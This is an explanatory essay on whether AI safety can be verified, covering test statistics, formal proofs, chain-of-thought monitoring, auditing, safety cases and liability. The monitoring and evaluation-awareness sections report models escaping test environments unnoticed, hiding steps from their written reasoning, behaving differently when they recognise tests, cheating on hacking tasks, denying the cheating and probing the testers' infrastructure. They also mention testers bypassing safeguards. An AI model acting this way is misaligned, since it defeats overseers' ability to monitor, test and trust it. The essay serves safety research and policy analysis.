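If a model passes n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

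Somebody also has to judge the answers, and at a minute each, three million would take 25 people a year. A company would probably use another model as the judge, but if that model detects only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

Public tests are too small to verify very low failure rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, examined eight widely used sets of test questions. The largest has 2,100 questions, and passing them all shows only that a model's failure rate is below about one in 700. Kaur still thinks such tests are worth running. If a dangerous model would fail in 1% of cases, 299 questions give a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and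 tests. Without both numbers, outsiders cannot calculate how much a result shows about the true failure rate.

The rule also assumes that each test adds new information, but many test questions are variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to questions from the same template. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 questions provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

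Changed conditions are a more serious problem. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that the calculation holds only for tests drawn from actual operating conditions. A credit score that passes a test on three million loans from a boom may do badly in a recession. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test requests with about 9,000 real user messages and found that the test requests were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Passing a test on these sets is therefore little evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use, as with China's chatbot tests. The comparison doesn't show how well the sets represent real attackers.

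The calculation doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion gets around a model's safeguards, three million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, it may work nearly every time. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and that the time needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. For this kind of risk, the time a skilled attacker needs is a more useful measure than a failure rate.

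Skilled testers can also provide more evidence than a long list of questions, if someone knows how good they are. Suppose a team can break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team could instead break 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur suggests measuring a team's success rate on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such models, but almost none publish the result.

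Updates also make verification harder, because a test record without failures applies only to the version tested. A developer that updates its model every month would need 36 million tests a year to show a failure rate of one in a million for every version. Most updates probably change little, but the developer can't assume this of any particular update, since small changes in training sometimes have unexpected effects.

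Testers can learn something about rare failures from fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They then used the riskiest questions in a small sample to predict the riskiest in a much larger one. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but rather imprecise for a legal limit. The method also assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, so it doesn't help with a recession or with an attacker who learns from each attempt.

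### Mathematical proof

Formal verification proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. For example, an engineer might want to prove something about a tiny neural network that scores loan applicants by their income *x*, where 1 is average. The property to prove is that the score is at least 0.4 for every income from 0.9 to 1.1. For these incomes, the first of the network's two artificial neurons outputs *x*, the second outputs *x* − 0.5, and the score is the first output minus the second.

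Over this range, the first neuron's output lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.6. These bounds guarantee a score of at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which isn't enough. If the engineer splits the range at 1.0 and repeats the calculation, the guaranteed minimum rises to 0.4 in each half, which completes the proof. But the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each of 100 inputs in half produces about 10³⁰ combinations.

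Modern tools use much better estimates and split the problem only where necessary. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs. One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a defined set of dangerous positions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that compares current tools on standard hardware for speed and for the size of problem they can handle. Earlier contests included an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters, but the properties were narrow, typically that tiny changes to a particular picture don't change its label. Nobody has proved anything comparable to "this chatbot is safe" for a large language model.

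People who think the safety of a very complex system can never be fully verified sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. This rules out a safety checker that works on all programs, always reaches an answer and is never wrong.

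The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, or a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A regulator could therefore accept only systems that come with a proof, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever on inputs of any length. If a language model's prompts and answers have a maximum length, the number of cases is finite, and in principle they could be checked one by one. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the situation the theorem describes, although engineers can limit its time and memory.

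Defining "safe" precisely is the harder part, and a correct proof of the wrong property would not protect anyone. An engineer can state that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same, and can prove this for some models. Fairness, however, has several mathematical definitions that conflict with one another, and there is no accepted mathematical definition of helping someone build a biological weapon. A paragraph on growing bacteria might help a biology student or a terrorist, depending on what each already knows and what equipment they have.

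The most ambitious attempt to deal with this is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

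For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model would contain the equations for how electricity flows, and the specification might require that no cable exceed its capacity and no hospital lose power. The AI would submit each plan to the verifier, and the grid would carry out only plans that pass. The AI itself could be as opaque as any other large model, because people would only need to understand the equations and the specification, which is easier than understanding billions of parameters.

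*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson and also from 2024, sets out the main objections. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI that designs a pathogen or manipulates voters, nobody has an accurate enough model of human bodies or societies, or the measurements to put into it. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out the way the disaster would happen. The overall limit is then about 1%, or 10,000 times the proven limit.

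Supporters can reply that a world model may be deliberately cautious and include several competing theories, and that a system can switch to a safe mode when events contradict its model. Proofs also take less work to produce now that AI systems can write long ones that a computer can check. But easier proofs don't make the world model more accurate. The proposal therefore looks promising for power grids, medical pumps and the spending limits of a lending agent, but much less so for a general-purpose public chatbot.

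### Internal workings and written reasoning

*Interpretability* researchers try to find out what a model's internal numbers represent. One tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is about to give an answer that it internally represents as false. A positive result can be good evidence, especially if researchers then alter the activity and the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. Failing to find something is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because a large model may represent it in ways that the probe's designers didn't anticipate.

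Probes also need to be very accurate when bad behaviour is rare. If 100 of an agent's million actions are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,100 alarms, only 95 of which are correct. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses the feasibility of various ways to govern AI in use, describes monitoring of a model's internal activity as still at the research stage.

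Reading a model's *chain of thought* is easier. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer or act, and a person or another model can check these steps for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety because overseers might see that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

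Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail if the model solves the problem without writing down the important steps, or if it leaves out exactly the steps an overseer would want to see. The second danger looked fairly remote in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning when told to.

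In May, AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could all become more difficult. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. By December, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

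凤凰网科技's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being asked.

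In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs there. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring still works best where misbehaviour takes a lot of effort.

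OpenAI's own research helps explain the trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

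Developers may be able to slow or reverse the decline in how well models' reasoning can be monitored, though AISI sees no sign that it will reverse by itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The method did not require training against a particular monitor, which might only have taught the models to fool it. However, these were test models with known defects, and it isn't clear whether the method works as well on the largest commercial models.

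A company also controls who can read its models' reasoning. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models only summaries, while Anthropic can return the full text, a summary or nothing. An outside examiner who sees only a summary has to trust that it is accurate.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because all the calculations about testing assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even three million passed tests provide little evidence of how it will behave in use.

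The ability to recognize testing or monitoring is now common among AI models. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

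A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often its behaviour changed. Researchers can sometimes measure how much this suspicion affects behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with recognising tests in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Combining testing with interpretability in this way is probably more informative than using either alone, but it works only if researchers have found all the relevant activity. A company can also build tests from real tasks, or compare a model's test results with its later behaviour in use.

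Models may also misbehave openly during a test. AISI gave five leading models hacking tasks and looked for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI says its monitor may have missed some cases, so its counts are minimums. In one case, after AISI misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. A high score in such a test may therefore reflect cheating more than hacking skill, and a regulator would have to read the records of individual attempts to find out.

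### Auditing the company

If the model is hard to examine, a regulator can examine the people and procedures around it. An auditor's level of access largely determines what they can conclude. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need much more than the ability to ask a model questions.

| What the auditor gets | What it allows | What can stay hidden |
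|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Measuring how often the finished product fails | Whether the model or an outside filter prevented the harm |
| Full reasoning and a version without safeguards | Measuring dangerous abilities directly | Steps that the model doesn't write down |
| Parameters and internal activity | Using probes, or training the model further to bring out hidden abilities | What the company knew and which tests it abandoned |
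| Training data, documents, logs and staff | Checking whether the company did what it reported | Problems that nobody there has noticed |

An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 supports giving auditors deeper access to models. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the researchers had planted the objective themselves, but few other studies test auditors against a known answer.

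An auditor with access to every document may still not be independent. It may write a mild report if the company chose it, pays it and can end the contract. US law reduces a similar problem in financial auditing by requiring the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years and by having a public board inspect the auditors, but AI auditing has no such board.

OpenAI has started to build some of these protections voluntarily. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. They are to work in a secure environment on its premises and talk to employees, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This gives them far better access than most outsiders have had. But OpenAI chose the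 assessors and calls the scheme a pilot, so if they find something the company doesn't like, they have less protection than an inspector with legal powers would.

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings together different kinds of evidence, with support for each step. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The company has to write down why it thinks the system is safe, so critics can challenge each step.

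*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new abilities bring new complexity. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

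A safety case for such a training run might claim that the model can't attack outside systems, because the test environment contains it and a monitor will notice if it gets out. Suppose the environment fails in 10% of serious attempts and the monitor in 20%. If the failures are independent, both will fail in 2% of attempts. *R-BED* recommends against assuming independence without evidence, and without that assumption the rate of joint failure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. This caution seems well justified for AI, because a model clever enough to find a hole in its environment may also be clever enough to make its actions look harmless. The 35-second limit needs similar scrutiny, since an agent that takes ten actions a second could take another 350 before it stops.

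A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its writers had missed the danger and largely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. OpenAI's safety cases will count as verification only when someone outside the company can examine the evidence and reject the argument.

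### What aviation and medicine have that AI lacks

Aviation law sets a far stricter standard than any AI law. The designer of an airliner must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators define in guidance as about one such failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule for clean tests, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that rate.

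Designers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Engineers know the failure rates from long experience, understand the physics, and can keep the systems independent by putting them in different places with different power supplies. This calculation doesn't work for two copies of a language model, because they have the same weaknesses and will often make the same mistake on the same input.

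Aviation is the industry people most often hold up as a model for AI, but its regulators don't give a failure probability to software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles AI. Their rules for software are mostly about process, and require more thorough development and checking when a failure would be more serious. Asaadi, Denney and Pai tried to go further for machine learning in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), calculating how confident one could be that an autonomous aviation system had particular safety properties. This calculation is easier for a system with one narrow task than for a model with thousands of uses.

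Medicines are perhaps a better comparison, because nobody fully understands the human body either. Regulators rely on controlled trials and use the same statistics. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to the evidence on drug safety, explains that when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, the upper limit for its risk is three divided by the number of patients. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, when millions of people may take the drug.

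Drug trials work because a drug stays the same after approval and its chemistry doesn't depend on whether the patient is in a trial. Doctors also broadly agree on what liver failure is, and few people look for the circumstances in which a medicine could be used as a weapon. A large AI model has none of these advantages. Companies change it often, it may recognise a test and behave differently, people disagree about what counts as a failure, and some users look for ways to cause one.

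Other advantages of aviation and medicine come from institutions, and AI could have them too. Independent investigators study air accidents and publish their findings, so one airline's crash helps make other airlines safer. Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and a regulator can refuse approval. The EU's rules on incident reports and California's planned annual summaries are a start, but neither yet produces a shared record like the one aviation has built over decades.

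### Three views of what is possible

Some researchers think that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that every verifier, whether a person or a program, can be wrong and would itself need verifying. The strongest version of the view, which doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, holds that if a system can recognise tests, any finite set of observations fits both a safe system and one that is waiting for a better moment to cause harm. On this view, examiners who are less capable than the system may not recognise a dangerous plan even if they read it, and proofs don't help because nobody can write down all the ways the world might go wrong. If this is right, governments shouldn't allow the most capable systems at all, since no certificate could show that they were safe.

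Others think that adequate verification is attainable with enough money and access. In their view, it requires enough evidence about a particular model, use and period, rather than proof that the model is safe in every conceivable situation, a standard that no bridge or medicine meets either. A bank's lending agent could have proven spending limits, a tested model, a monitor that reads its reasoning, and an auditor with full access. Many present weaknesses come from choices that companies could change, such as how they train their models and what they let outsiders see. Developers spend far more on making models capable than on making them easy to check, so the current state of verification may be a poor guide to what is possible.

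On the third view, verification before release is mostly unnecessary if liability and incident response work. Society doesn't verify surgeons or lorry drivers in any depth. It makes them or their employers pay for the harm they cause, and it learns from accidents. Companies know their own systems better than regulators do, and the threat of large damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. The usual objection is that a company worth €50 billion can't pay for a disaster that costs €500 billion. In answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that the company pays for the risk before the disaster happens.

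These views lead to different predictions. If verification is attainable, auditors should find deliberately hidden dangers in the most capable models and keep finding them as models improve. Developers' forecasts of failure rates before release should also match the rates seen afterwards. If verification is impossible, hidden dangers should increasingly escape even auditors with complete access. The evidence so far is mixed. AISI's results support the pessimists, because monitoring has become harder within a single year. The success of three of the four audit teams and of Bakker and Anwar's training method supports the optimists, but in both cases researchers had built the problem themselves and knew what it was. Repeating the hidden-objective experiment every year, with the newest models and more teams, would be one of the most useful things an institute like AISI could fund.

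For now, it seems reasonable to conclude that specific claims about a system's safety can be verified but general ones cannot. An engineer can prove that an agent never spends more than €5,000, and a tester can show that a credit score identifies most defaulters among applicants like last year's. But nobody can currently show that a frontier model will never help with a biological weapon.

The case for relying on liability depends mainly on whether investigators can establish what went wrong and who was responsible. The case is strongest for harms that are fairly common, limited and easy to trace, such as a lending agent overcharging customers. But liability requires some of the same tools as verification. To learn why an agent broke into a company's network, a court will need reliable logs and readable reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines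 accountability. If models keep getting harder to monitor, victims will also find it harder to prove their cases.
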